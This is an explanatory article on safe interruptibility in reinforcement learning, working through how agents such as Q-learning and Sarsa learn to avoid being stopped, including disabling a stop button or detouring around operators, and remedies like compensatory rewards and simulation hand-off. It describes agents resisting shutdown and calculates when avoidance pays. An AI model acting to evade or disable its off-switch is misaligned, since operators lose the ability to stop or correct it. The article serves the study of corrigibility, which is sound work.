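# When a reinforcement learner learns to avoid being interrupted

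## What an interruption is to a reinforcement learner

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a computer program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Agents make mistakes in training, and the people who train them often step in. An interruption is any event in which an operator or a rule stops the agent, freezes it or replaces its action. For example, an operator may press a stop button, a safety rule may freeze a robot's motors, or a driver may take back the wheel.

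Interruptions during learning affect the data the agent learns from. Orseau and Armstrong warned in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that if an agent expects reward from a course of action that an operator keeps cutting short, it may in the long run learn to avoid the interruptions, for example by disabling the stop button. Interruption avoidance here means behaviour that makes interruptions less likely. The same button can teach one learner to avoid it and leave another indifferent, and explaining why starts with how the learning rule handles a press of the button.

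### A robot with a stop button

For example, a robot might carry parcels, one at a time, from a loading dock to an office. A state describes the situation at one moment, here mostly the robot's location. In each state the robot has a few possible actions. At the dock it can enter a corridor or go out into the yard. From the corridor it can go forward to the office or back to the dock. The route through the yard takes one step more than the route through the corridor. Delivering the parcel earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while every other step earns 0. The next episode begins at the dock with a new parcel.

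The robot's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks an action in each state. The goal of training is a policy with a high return. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the corridor route has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The yard route has a return of 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the corridor is better as long as nobody presses the button.

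Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the discount factor γ as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. If an operator ended episodes with the same probability at every step, regardless of where the robot was or what it did, the effect on the learner would be the same as lowering γ. The robot would lean towards quick routes, but it would have no particular place or action to avoid. For interruptions to change its behaviour in any other way, their probability has to depend on what the robot does.

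Suppose the operator sits beside the corridor and presses the button only there, and a switch on the dock wall disconnects the button. Flipping the switch takes the robot one step. The state must then also include the switch's position, or the learner could never connect the flip with what happens later in the corridor.

### The term in which Q-learning and Sarsa differ

Q-learning and Sarsa are two of the oldest model-free learners, which adjust their estimates from experience without predicting what will happen next. Watkins and Dayan published on Q-learning in 1992, and Rummery and Niranjan introduced Sarsa in 1994. In their simplest form, both keep a table of Q-values, where Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s. The robot mostly picks the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes tries a random one, so that every entry gets some data.

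After each step the learner has the old state s, the action a, the reward r and the new state s′. It then changes one entry of the table:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. It moves towards a target, which consists of the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of everything still to come. That estimate comes out of the learner's own table, a practice with the name of bootstrapping. The two rules agree in everything except this one term. Q-learning fills it with the highest Q-value in the new state, whichever action the robot goes on to take. Sarsa fills it with the Q-value of a′, the action the robot really takes next. (The name spells out the sequence s, a, r, s′, a′.)

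For this reason Sarsa is an on-policy learner, meaning that it estimates the value of the policy it is following, including its random actions. Q-learning is off-policy, and can estimate the value of the best policy while the robot follows another. Murphy notes that it can use data from any source, such as older versions of the policy or the logs of a different system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard illustration, a walk to a goal where the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. A walker that sometimes steps at random will sometimes fall off. Q-learning still assigns the edge path the highest value, because it estimates the value of walking without random steps. Sarsa includes those steps in its estimates, so it assigns a higher value to a path further from the cliff.

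An interruption can act much like a slip that somebody else causes. Suppose Q-learning and Sarsa both have accurate Q-values for the robot before the operator arrives. From the corridor, going forward is worth 10 and going back to the dock is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The robot enters the corridor and its policy selects "forward", but the operator presses a button that makes it go back. Each learner then updates its estimate for entering the corridor. Q-learning uses the value of the best action, forward, so its target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and its estimate doesn't change. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot took, back, so its target is 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. With α = 0.1, this one press lowers Sarsa's estimate from 9 to about 8.83, still above the yard's 8.1. Working out what happens over thousands of presses requires convergence proofs.

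Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly, without the table. The basic version, REINFORCE, runs a whole episode and then changes the probability of each action in proportion to the return from that step onwards, so an action followed by a large return becomes more likely. If the operator freezes the robot in the corridor, the return is 0 and the policy doesn't change, while every completed run through the yard raises the probability of choosing the yard. Interruptions can therefore push the policy away from the corridor without any estimate of how bad the corridor is. Many current versions, such as A2C (advantage actor-critic), also learn the value of each state and use it to make the updates less noisy. Policy-gradient methods are mostly on-policy. The basic formula holds only if the policy itself chose the actions in the episode, which is no longer true when an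 operator substitutes an action.

A model-based planner chooses actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. Often it first learns its model from the same records of states, actions and rewards. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) notes that such agents need less experience than model-free ones, but that errors in the model carry over into the policy. If the robot's model includes a 30 per cent chance of being frozen in the corridor, the planner values the corridor at 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 and takes the yard, which it values at 8.1. If the model also covers what the switch does, the planner can work out that the switch is useful before the robot has ever flipped it. A model-free learner can learn this only by flipping the switch, by accident or in exploration, and collecting the reward that follows.

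### How a stop gets into the data

In one earlier example the button replaced an action, and in another it froze the robot. An operator may see these as variants of the same stop, but they give the learner different data. A stop can enter that data in three main ways.

An interruption can be an override, in which the robot executes a different action from the one it chose. Orseau and Armstrong set up their problem this way because they want the learner to treat interruptions as external to the task. They temporarily change the agent's behaviour and leave the environment and its observations unchanged, so the record looks as if the agent had chosen the other action itself. But the software could log either the chosen action or the executed one. Logging the executed action correctly records that going back from the corridor leads to the dock, whereas pairing the chosen action with that outcome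 falsely records that going forward sometimes leads there.

An interruption can also be modeled as a change of state. The agent chooses its action and is then frozen in place or moved elsewhere. The off-switch task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) works this way. The agent moves around a small grid, and an interruption holds it in its cell until the episode ends while it keeps losing 1 point per step.

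The third way is to end the episode. The software usually marks the last step as final, which makes the learner drop the term for future reward and use only that step's reward as its target. This is correct if nothing more could have happened. If the episode was only cut short, the learner can instead keep the term and fill it with its estimate of the value of the state the robot was in.

The table shows the effect of one press in the corridor, just after the robot has chosen to go forward. Starting from the accurate values above, it gives the target that Q-learning moves the entry for going forward towards. Without a press, the target is 10.

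| How the press enters the data | What the log holds | Target for "forward" |
|---|---|---|
| Override, logged with the executed action | corridor, back, dock | none; the entry for "back" gets the update |
| Override, logged with the chosen action | corridor, forward, dock | 8.1 |
| Change of state: the operator carries the robot to the dock | corridor, forward, dock | 8.1 |
| Change of state: frozen, with no further reward | corridor, forward, frozen | 0 |
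| End of episode, as a true ending | corridor, forward, end | 0 |
| End of episode, as a mere cut-off | corridor, forward, still in corridor | 9 |

The second and third rows contain identical data, so no learner could tell them apart. An onlooker also could not distinguish the two versions of an ended episode, but their figures are 0 and 9.

Designers often make this choice without noticing. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) presents a widely used library that connects learners to environments and gives the two kinds of ending separate names. Termination means that the agent has reached a state in which the task is over, and truncation means that time ran out. The paper's example is a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is treated as a termination, the learner has no reason to avoid a crash just past the line, whereas if it is treated as a truncation,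 the learner drives as if the race went on. OpenAI Gym, the library's predecessor and for years the standard, did not clearly separate the two.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) call it a "common mistake" to treat a training time limit as a real ending when the task itself has no limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), on simulated walking, lists the handling of time limits among the choices that shape the final policy, and says it is often overlooked or undocumented. Both papers are about time limits rather than human operators, but Pardo and colleagues add that their remedy, keeping the estimate of future reward at a cut-off, applies to any early ending whose cause lies outside the environment. A stop button is such a cause if the designer doesn't consider it part of the task. A programmer who connects the button to the library's end-of-task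 signal sets the value of being stopped to zero, probably without realizing that this assigns it a value.

Their analysis also shows that a learner with no clock among its inputs can mistake a time limit for a property of a state. If every episode ends after T steps, an agent that stays in its starting state throughout meets the ending there about once in T steps, while an agent that always leaves immediately never meets it there. An operator who stops a robot at a fixed hour could cause the same confusion.

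Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding the interrupted episodes is also likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if the operator stops the robot whenever the corridor is crowded, the remaining episodes show a corridor that is always clear.

### Avoiding, seeking and indifference

A learner avoids interruptions if being interrupted during training leads it to behave in ways that make interruptions rarer. It can also learn to seek them. As Leike and colleagues explain, if shutdown means a return of 0 from then on, an agent that expects a positive return does better by preventing shutdown, and one that expects a negative return does better by causing it. Suppose the parcel robot lost 1 point per step and earned nothing for delivery. A button that ended the episode would prevent further losses, so the corridor, with the operator beside it, would gain in value. If the button instead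 froze the robot while it kept losing points, as in the off-switch gridworld, being interrupted would lower its return.

Indifference means that interruptions do not change what the agent learns to do. Safe interruptibility, as Orseau and Armstrong define it, is a strict form of indifference in which an agent interrupted during learning still converges to the behaviour that is best if it is never interrupted again. Unchanged behaviour alone is weaker evidence of indifference. If the operator freezes the robot on one corridor trip in twenty, the value of the corridor route falls from 9 to 8.55, which is still above the alternative's 8.1. The robot keeps using the corridor and looks indifferent, but its Q-values have changed, and somewhat more frequent stops would make it switch routes.

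The robot can avoid interruption in two ways that an operator would judge very differently. It can go round by the yard, where nobody stops it, or it can flip the switch and then use the corridor. Going round leaves the button working and is sometimes even what the operator hoped for, as when a robot keeps off a staircase because people always stopped it there. If the robot flips the switch, the operator can no longer use the button at all, even in emergencies that never came up in training. Both options take one extra step and have a Q-value of 8.1 in the learner's table, and which one a trained robot settles on may depend on which it happened to try first.

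A reinforcement learner can learn to avoid interruption without fear, a self-model or a wish to survive. The parcel robot's table is a short list of numbers with no entry for the robot's own existence, and the update rules would handle a locked door in the corridor the same way they handle a freeze. Reversing the sign of the rewards makes the same learning rule steer the robot towards an episode-ending button instead of away from it.

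## Frequency and cost of interruptions for a warehouse robot

Orseau and Armstrong introduce the problem with a robot in a warehouse. It can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because carrying is the more important job. It rains half the time. When the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it back inside, and it earns 0. A trip earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. If a share p of trips ends in a shutdown, a trip earns 1 − p on average, which is less than the reward for sorting once p exceeds 40 per cent.

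This calculation treats a trip as a single step, but in Orseau and Armstrong's diagram, going outside is a separate action with a reward of 0. If the robot came back in with every box, a trip would take two steps and earn 0.5 per step in perfect weather, so sorting would be better even without interruptions. If the robot instead stayed out and carried a box at every step until it rained, it would earn (1 − p)/(1 + p) per step in the long run, which is 0.6 at p = 25 per cent. The robot still has good reason to stay indoors when half the trips end in a shutdown, but the figure of 40 per cent holds only if going out takes no time.

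### When avoidance pays

The same comparison works for any interruption. Suppose an uninterrupted run is worth G, an interrupted run is worth H, and interruptions come with probability p. Suppose also that some action rules them out at a cost of c. Without that action, the average run is worth (1 − p)G + pH, which is the same as G − p(G − H). With it, every run is worth G − c. Avoidance therefore pays when

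c < p(G − H).

In the warehouse, G is 1, H is 0 and staying inside lowers the return by 0.4, so the threshold is again 40 per cent. For the parcel robot with the switch on the dock wall, an uninterrupted run is worth 9 and flipping the switch lowers the return by 0.9. If the operator freezes the robot for good, H is 0 and flipping the switch gives a higher return once p exceeds 10 per cent. If the operator only carries the robot back to the dock, it can still deliver the parcel later, and H has to include everything it earns after the interruption. At the break-even point, H is then 0.81 × 8.1, or about 6.6, which raises the threshold to 37 per cent.

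The table gives the highest cost at which avoidance breaks even, with G = 1.

| Probability of interruption | H = 0 | H = 0.5 | H = 1 | H = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 | −0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.1 |

If H equals G, the robot loses no reward by being stopped, so avoidance isn't worthwhile however often interruptions occur. If H is greater than G, avoidance lowers the robot's expected reward even when the avoiding action itself loses none, and the robot gains by causing interruptions. An action that raises the probability of interruption from p to q is then worthwhile if the action itself loses less than (q − p)(H − G) in reward.

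The formula assumes that the robot loses reward to avoidance in every run. Some avoiding actions have longer-lasting effects, and one that prevents many interruptions can be worthwhile even if it loses a lot of reward. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a small grid in which this happens. A Q-learning robot earns 10 points for every step it spends in a blue cell and loses 1 point for every step elsewhere. A simulated person walks around the grid and occasionally presses a button, which makes the robot move by remote control in a random direction. The robot can also walk to the button and disable it.

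A robot trained without the button scored 9,967 points in a trial of 1,000 steps. When the person pressed the button 50 times per trial, the same robot scored 5,655, a loss of about 86 points per press. A robot trained with the button learned to disable it before starting work and scored 9,945, so the detour lowered its score by 22 points. Disabling the button would make up for that loss even if the person pressed it only about once every four trials.

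A newer calculation adds a reward for putting up with the interruptions. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a simulated child that earns r per step from its own activity and a separate reward R for serving its mother's requests. The child can also spend a step switching her off, after which she never interrupts it again. The two options are equally good when

R/r = γ³p / (1 − γ + γp),

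where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, the ratio is about 0.14 for p = 0.01, 0.59 for p = 0.1 and 0.82 for p = 0.5. Below it, the child does better by switching her off. The more often the mother interrupts, the more the child must earn by serving her, and a designer who raises the child's other earnings has to raise R in proportion.

### How many episodes a rare interruption needs

An incentive to avoid interruptions has no effect until it shows up in the learner's data. If interruptions occur on average once per 1,000 episodes, there is a 37 per cent chance that the first 1,000 episodes contain none. The learner needs about 3,000 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

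One interruption is also too little evidence to tell whether avoidance raises the average return. Suppose that G is 1, H is 0 and avoidance lowers the return by c = p/2, half the average loss from interruptions. The learner has to detect that ordinary runs average 1 − p, while runs with the avoiding action always return 1 − p/2. Over n ordinary runs, the standard error of their average is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the gap of p/2 reaches two standard errors when n = 16(1 − p)/p. That is 16 runs if the operator interrupts half of them, 144 for one in ten, and about 16,000 for one in 1,000.

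The learner must also try the action that avoids interruption. Suppose it has four actions and picks one at random on a tenth of its steps. If disabling the button takes three particular actions in a row, none of which it currently prefers, it will complete the sequence about once in 64,000 attempts. Even then, it will usually gain nothing, because in 999 episodes out of 1,000 nobody would have pressed the button. Similarly, Riedl and Harrison note that the further the button is from the blue cell, the longer the robot takes to discover that disabling it helps. Their robot had plenty of data, with 50 presses in each of 10,000 training trials. They expect that a robot may never learn to disable the button if people rarely interrupt it and it can easily get back to work.

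Sparse data can also make a learner avoid interruptions when doing so lowers its average reward. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, a single interruption lowers the estimate for an ordinary run from 1 to 0.9. If avoidance reduces the reward by 0.05, fifty times the average loss it prevents at a rate of 1 in 1,000, avoidance now looks better than an ordinary run. The learner switches to avoidance and goes back only after random exploration has produced seven more ordinary runs without an interruption. Testing the robot just after the interruption would reveal a habit that more training would remove.

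Orseau and Armstrong point out that very frequent interruptions can also keep the agent from exploring enough. A warehouse robot that people stop on every trip never receives the reward of 1, so it has no evidence that it would gain anything by preventing the interruptions.

### Interruptions that no action can influence

An agent cannot avoid interruptions that are equally likely whatever it does, even if they are frequent and take away much of its reward. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of the warehouse robot's runs is stopped, indoors or outdoors, and a stopped run earns 0. This halves the expected reward to 0.3 for sorting and 0.5 for carrying, so the robot still prefers carrying.

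Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event "unriggable" if its probability is the same under every policy, whatever has happened so far. They prove that an agent which receives a fixed reward whenever such an event occurs behaves as if the event were impossible, however low that reward is.

The loss from each interruption does have to be constant, though. If a shutdown makes the robot drop what it is holding, the loss depends on the load, and the robot may learn to carry fewer fragile things. It would then be adapting to interruptions without making them rarer. A bigger limitation is that operators seldom press stop buttons at random. A stop button is useful because a person can press it in response to what the robot is doing, but this also lets the robot influence how often it is interrupted. Even a purely random timer is unriggable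 only while the robot cannot reach it.

### Compensating the agent

If the operator needs to respond to the robot's behaviour, the designer can still try to remove the difference between G and H. Leaving interrupted runs out of the training data doesn't achieve this. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a worked example of the bias this introduces, which Orseau and Armstrong warned about. An agent can choose action b, worth γ/2, or action a, worth γ/3. Action a leads at random to a good or a bad continuation, and an operator interrupts every run that takes the bad one. Once the designer deletes those runs, only good continuations remain in the data, so the estimate for a rises to 2γ/3, and more training doesn't correct the error. The agent switches to a, the worse action, and the operator has to interrupt it more often than before.

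Riedl and Harrison reject two other simple remedies. Switching off learning while someone holds the button down doesn't help if it ends the trial, because the robot still collects less reward in trials with a press. Hiding the button from the robot's sensors doesn't help either. If the robot happens to lock the operator out of the room, its trials last longer, so it can learn to lock the door without any information about a button.

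Orseau and Armstrong credit Armstrong with a first attempt at a solution, which gives the agent extra reward to make up for what it loses when interrupted. The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. An AI that prefers not to be blown up has a reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function, which assigns a value to every possible future, without having to understand the rest of the function.

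Take all the futures that share the same history up to the moment when a stop signal either gets through or fails. Let U₁ be the average utility of the futures in which it gets through, and U₀ the average of those in which it fails. Armstrong replaces the utility u of every future in which the signal gets through with

u − U₁ + U₀.

Their average is now U₀, the same as if the signal had failed. He proves that the AI's decisions before that moment no longer depend on how likely the signal is to get through.

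For the warehouse robot, this means giving it, for each shutdown, the reward it would have received if the button had failed in the same weather. If a wet box is worth as much as a dry one, that reward is 1. If a wet box is worth 0.7, the reward should be 0.7, because a reward of 1 would make a shutdown better than finishing the job. With a reward of 0.7, the robot still has a reason to prefer dry days, as its owners presumably do, but no reason to avoid being shut down in the rain.

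*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) extended the method to an agent whose operators replace its goals. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) gave one formula for both cases, in which the compensatory reward equals the value the agent expected under its old reward and policy, minus the value it expects under the new ones. Q-learning needs no compensation for an override because it is off-policy. For Sarsa, Armstrong and O'Rourke derive a correction from the gap between the Q-values of the chosen and executed actions. In the parcel robot's corridor, this correction is 0.1 × 0.9 × (10 − 8.1) = 0.171, the amount by which one press lowered Sarsa's estimate.

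The method relies on accurate values. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true probabilities of its environment, which a learner that is still training does not. If the compensatory reward is too small, the agent has an incentive to avoid the interruption equal to p times the shortfall, and if it is too large, the agent has an incentive to seek the interruption. The error can be large early in training. A robot that has never delivered a box has no reason to expect any reward from a trip, so compensation based on its own estimate would be 0. Riedl and Harrison add that the designer must attach the compensation to the right states, or disabling the button may still have the highest value.

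The amount also depends on when the designer calculates it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that compensates the agent with the reward it expects once it has reached the place where the button works. Suppose the robot expects a reward of 0.8 from there, while a detour that avoids the place is worth 0.9. Compensation of 0.8 makes up for the shutdown, but the robot still gets 0.1 more by taking the detour. If the detour were worth slightly less than 0.8, the robot would allow the shutdown. The paper calls this version brittle and suggests giving the agent what it would have received by avoiding the shutdown.

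An agent that is perfectly indifferent to the button also has no reason to protect it. Armstrong acknowledges that the agent may take the button apart if it needs the materials, and that it might build other agents without the same indifference. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction from its own program, and propose making the correction slightly too large so that the agent does better by keeping it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) has a similar aim. It includes a requirement that an agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button, and presents a method claimed to work for any goal.

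### Continuing the task in a simulation

Riedl and Harrison wanted to avoid calculating a compensating reward. In their design, pressing the button disconnects the learning program from the robot's body and connects it to a simulation of the same surroundings. The program keeps working and collecting reward there while a person moves the real robot out of danger by remote control. If the simulation is good enough, the training data contain no loss, so H equals G and no one has to estimate either.

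When the interruption ends, the person may have left the real robot far from its work, and the trip back earns no reward. If the program took over at once, the lost reward would lower its Q-values. Riedl and Harrison therefore have a non-learning copy of the program drive the real robot back while the original continues in the simulation. Once the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the program has ever received, the software deletes the copy and reconnects the original.

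They tested the design in the grid with the blue cell.

| Presses and treatment | Points per trial | Learns to disable the button |
|---|---|---|
| No presses | 9,967 | no |
| Presses only after training | 5,655 | no |
| Presses during training | 9,945 | yes |
| Presses during training, with simulation and gradual return | 9,967 | no |
| Presses during training, with simulation and immediate return | 9,758 | no |

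With the full design, the robot scored as much as it would have if nobody had pressed the button, although it spent 263 of the 1,000 steps under remote control or on the way back.

A learner can fail to discover an incentive, as the robot did with the immediate return. This return lowered its score by 209 points per trial, and disabling the button would have lowered it by only about 22, yet the robot never learned to do so in 10,000 trials. After Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for steps outside the blue cell, the robot disabled the button every time with the immediate return, but not with the gradual one.

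These results come from a grid that a computer can simulate perfectly. A real robot would need a simulation that matches its cameras and depth sensors, with physics close enough that the same actions have the same results. The robot could learn to prevent interruptions if the task were harder in the simulation than in reality, or to cause them if it were easier. The gradual return also requires a policy that can already return the robot to the state with the highest reward, so the method suits a robot that has done much of its learning before anyone needs the button. Riedl and Harrison have no proof that a Q-learning robot will always leave the button alone under their design. They also rule out any guarantee for an agent that can inspect and change the circuits or code connecting it to its body.

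## Q-learning and Sarsa when interruptions override their actions

Riedl and Harrison could show only by experiment that their robot leaves the button alone. Orseau and Armstrong consider a narrower kind of interruption, one that overrides the learner's actions, and prove that Q-learning still learns the best uninterrupted behaviour. Sarsa needs a change to one term of its update to do the same.

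### The override as part of the agent

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption scheme with three components. The initiation function I assigns each state s a number between 0 and 1. It might be 1 when the robot's sensors detect the edge of a cliff or when a signal from the operator's remote control arrives, and 0 otherwise. The interruption policy π^INT picks the actions during an interruption, such as stepping back from the edge or stopping all motion. The bound θ, also between 0 and 1, scales I down and may change over time. At each step the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θI(s) and its own base policy π the rest of the time, so its actual behaviour is a mixture of the two:

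INT^θ(π)(a | s) = θ I(s) π^INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s).

Suppose that in the parcel robot's corridor, I is 1, θ is 0.9, the interruption policy always sends the robot back, and the base policy sends it forward 95 per cent of the time. The robot then goes forward with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 and back with probability 0.905.

In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, θ and I are properties of the agent. They give the probability that it follows the interruption policy once somebody has pressed the button, not the probability of a press, which depends on the environment. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) makes this division explicit by splitting an interruptible state into two, which differ only in whether an interruption signal has arrived. If the operator presses the button on 30 per cent of trips through the corridor and θ is 0.99, the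 robot obeys on 29.7 per cent of trips. Raising θ towards 1 makes the robot more likely to obey a press but doesn't change how often the operator presses the button.

Going forward from the corridor leads to the office whether or not the signal has arrived. The warehouse robot's shutdown in the rain is different because a person carries the robot inside, so going out then has a different outcome. For the theorems to cover that case, the designer would have the robot drive itself indoors under the interruption policy, and would log the action it executed.

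### What a safely interruptible learner has to achieve

To state safe interruptibility formally, let the agent train with interruptions up to time t, and then imagine switching them off for good. Let h_t be the agent's history up to that point. Write V^π(h_t) for its expected return if it carries on with its base policy, and V*(h_t) for the highest expected return that any policy could achieve from there. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a sequence θ_t that tends to 1 and for which

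V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 with probability 1.

Orseau and Armstrong also define a weaker version, in which only the gap's average over all steps so far has to approach zero. It suits agents that never entirely stop exploring.

Both returns start from the interrupted agent's actual history. If an override has left the robot in a far corner of the building, the definition compares its behaviour with the best behaviour from that corner. Without the condition that θ_t tends to 1, an agent that ignored every press would trivially satisfy the definition. The designer may choose how fast θ_t rises, and the proofs depend on this freedom.

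A policy that is already optimal passes the test automatically, so a designer could train the agent without interruptions and add the button afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong note that this doesn't help if the agent must keep learning in a changing environment while people interrupt it.

### Two states in which the best interrupted policy stays away

A designer might instead want the agent to collect as much reward as it can given that interruptions occur. Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state problem with a discount factor of 0.5 to show that this goal conflicts with safe interruptibility. In state s₁ the agent can take action b, which earns 0.9 and leaves it in s₁, or action a, which earns 1 and leads to s₂. In s₂, action a again earns 1, while b earns 0 and leads back to s₁. Interruptions happen only in s₂, where they force b with probability θ.

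Without interruptions, always taking a earns 1 per step and is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Always taking b is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. An agent that starts in s₁ and always takes b never enters s₂, so its 1.8 is safe whatever θ is. The value of a falls as θ rises, at a rate that depends on where a leads from s₂. If it keeps the agent in s₂, the values V₁ and V₂ of the two states satisfy

V₁ = 1 + ½V₂,

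V₂ = (1 − θ)(1 + ½V₂) + θ · ½V₁.

The solution is V₁ = 4/(2 + θ), which drops below 1.8 once θ exceeds 2/9. If a also leads from s₂ back to s₁, the second equation becomes V₂ = (1 − θ) + ½V₁. Then V₁ = 2 − 2θ/3, and b has the higher value once θ exceeds 0.3.

| θ | Always a, if a stays in s₂ | Always a, if a returns to s₁ | Always b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.93 | 1.8 |
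| 2/9 | 1.8 | 1.85 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.74 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.67 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.8 |

Orseau and Armstrong need only a rough bound for their proof, which is that always taking a is worth less than 1.75 when θ is at least 0.5. Because θ has to approach 1, it eventually passes 0.5, and from then on the policy with the most reward is to stay in s₁. If the interruptions stopped, the agent would keep earning 1.8 when it could earn 2. This gap of 0.2 never closes, so the policy fails even the weaker version of the definition. The agent has no button to disable, but it still avoids interruption by giving up a tenth of its reward to stay out of the state where overrides happen.

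### One forced step under three update rules

Suppose a learner's table holds the correct values for the same problem without interruptions. In s₁, a is worth 2 and b is worth 1.9 (0.9 now plus 1 from the best behaviour afterwards). In s₂, a is worth 2 and b is worth 1. The learner takes a in s₁, earns 1 and arrives in s₂. There its policy selects a, but an interruption makes it execute b, so it earns 0 and returns to s₁.

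Q-learning updates two entries, and neither changes. The target for a in s₁ is 1 + 0.5 × max(2, 1) = 2, and the target for b in s₂ is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, both equal to the current entries. The forced step provides only the correct information that b is a poor action in s₂. This doesn't affect the entry for a in s₁, because that target uses the value of the action the learner would take in s₂ if it weren't interrupted. Overrides therefore change how often each entry is updated, but not the value the updates move it towards.

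Orseau and Armstrong rely on an older convergence proof for Q-learning. The proof holds for data from any behaviour as long as every action keeps being taken in every state, and an interrupted policy can meet this condition. They conclude in Theorem 14 that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the stronger sense. The learning rates must also shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. This allows a rate of one over the number of updates but rules out a fixed rate such as 0.1.

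Sarsa fills the same term with the value of the executed action. Its target for a in s₁ is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the entry falls from 2 to 1.95. Three forced steps in a row bring it below the 1.9 for b. In the long run, Sarsa's entries settle at the solution of

Q(s, a) = r + γ E[ θ I(s′) Q(s′, a_INT) + (1 − θ I(s′)) max_b Q(s′, b) ],

where E averages over the next state s′ and over the action a_INT that the interruption policy picks there. With θ = 0, this is the equation that Q-learning solves. As θ approaches 1 in a state where I is 1, the maximum drops out and only the forced action counts. Orseau and Armstrong prove convergence by showing that the expected update shrinks the distance to the solution by a factor of γ, apart from noise that dies out along with exploration. In the two-state problem, the entry for a in s₁ ends at 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45 and the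 entry for b at 1.8. Sarsa learns to stay in s₁, and by their Theorem 15 it isn't safely interruptible even in the weaker sense.

A single counterexample refutes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that Sarsa avoids every override. If the detour loses more reward than the forced actions do, Sarsa doesn't learn to take it. The equation also implies that Sarsa won't learn to seek overrides once it has stopped exploring, because a forced action can at best equal the maximum. Early in training, it might learn to seek them, because an experienced operator may choose better actions than an untrained robot does. Sarsa would then raise its estimates for the places where the operator tends to step in.

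Orseau and Armstrong propose a repair called Safe Sarsa, which draws the next action for the update from the learner's own base policy. The learner still executes the forced action, and the table still records what that action led to. In the example, the base policy draws a except when it explores, so the target for a in s₁ is again 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Armstrong and O'Rourke's correction for Sarsa gives the same result by adding 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 to the target of 1.5. By Theorem 17, Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible in the stronger sense, under the same conditions as Q-learning.

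| Learner | Next-state value after the forced b | Target for a in s₁ | Final value of a in s₁ | Final value of b in s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2, the maximum | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Sarsa | 1, for the executed b | 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.8 |
| Safe Sarsa | 2, for an a drawn from its own policy | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |

The final values hold as θ approaches 1 and exploration approaches zero. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) later based a separate definition on this property of single updates, one that does not require convergence to the optimum.

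### Why the agent must sometimes ignore the button

If θ is 1 from the start and every visit to s₂ brings an interruption, the agent never executes a in s₂, so the Q-value for that action stays at its initial value. Q-learning still includes this arbitrary value when it takes the maximum over actions in s₂, so the initial value can determine whether the agent learns to avoid interruption. If the table starts at 0, Q-learning ends with 1.45 for a in s₁ and 1.8 for b, the same values that lead Sarsa to avoid s₂. If the table starts at 10, the value for a in s₁ settles at 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, and the agent keeps returning to s₂ and being interrupted.

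Learners must explore even without interruptions. Murphy gives the standard condition for Sarsa, that the policy be "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE). A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value. An ε-greedy policy, which picks a random action with probability ε, can satisfy GLIE if ε falls to zero slowly enough. Orseau and Armstrong adapt the condition by requiring the base policy to become greedy while the interrupted policy, which the agent actually follows, still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

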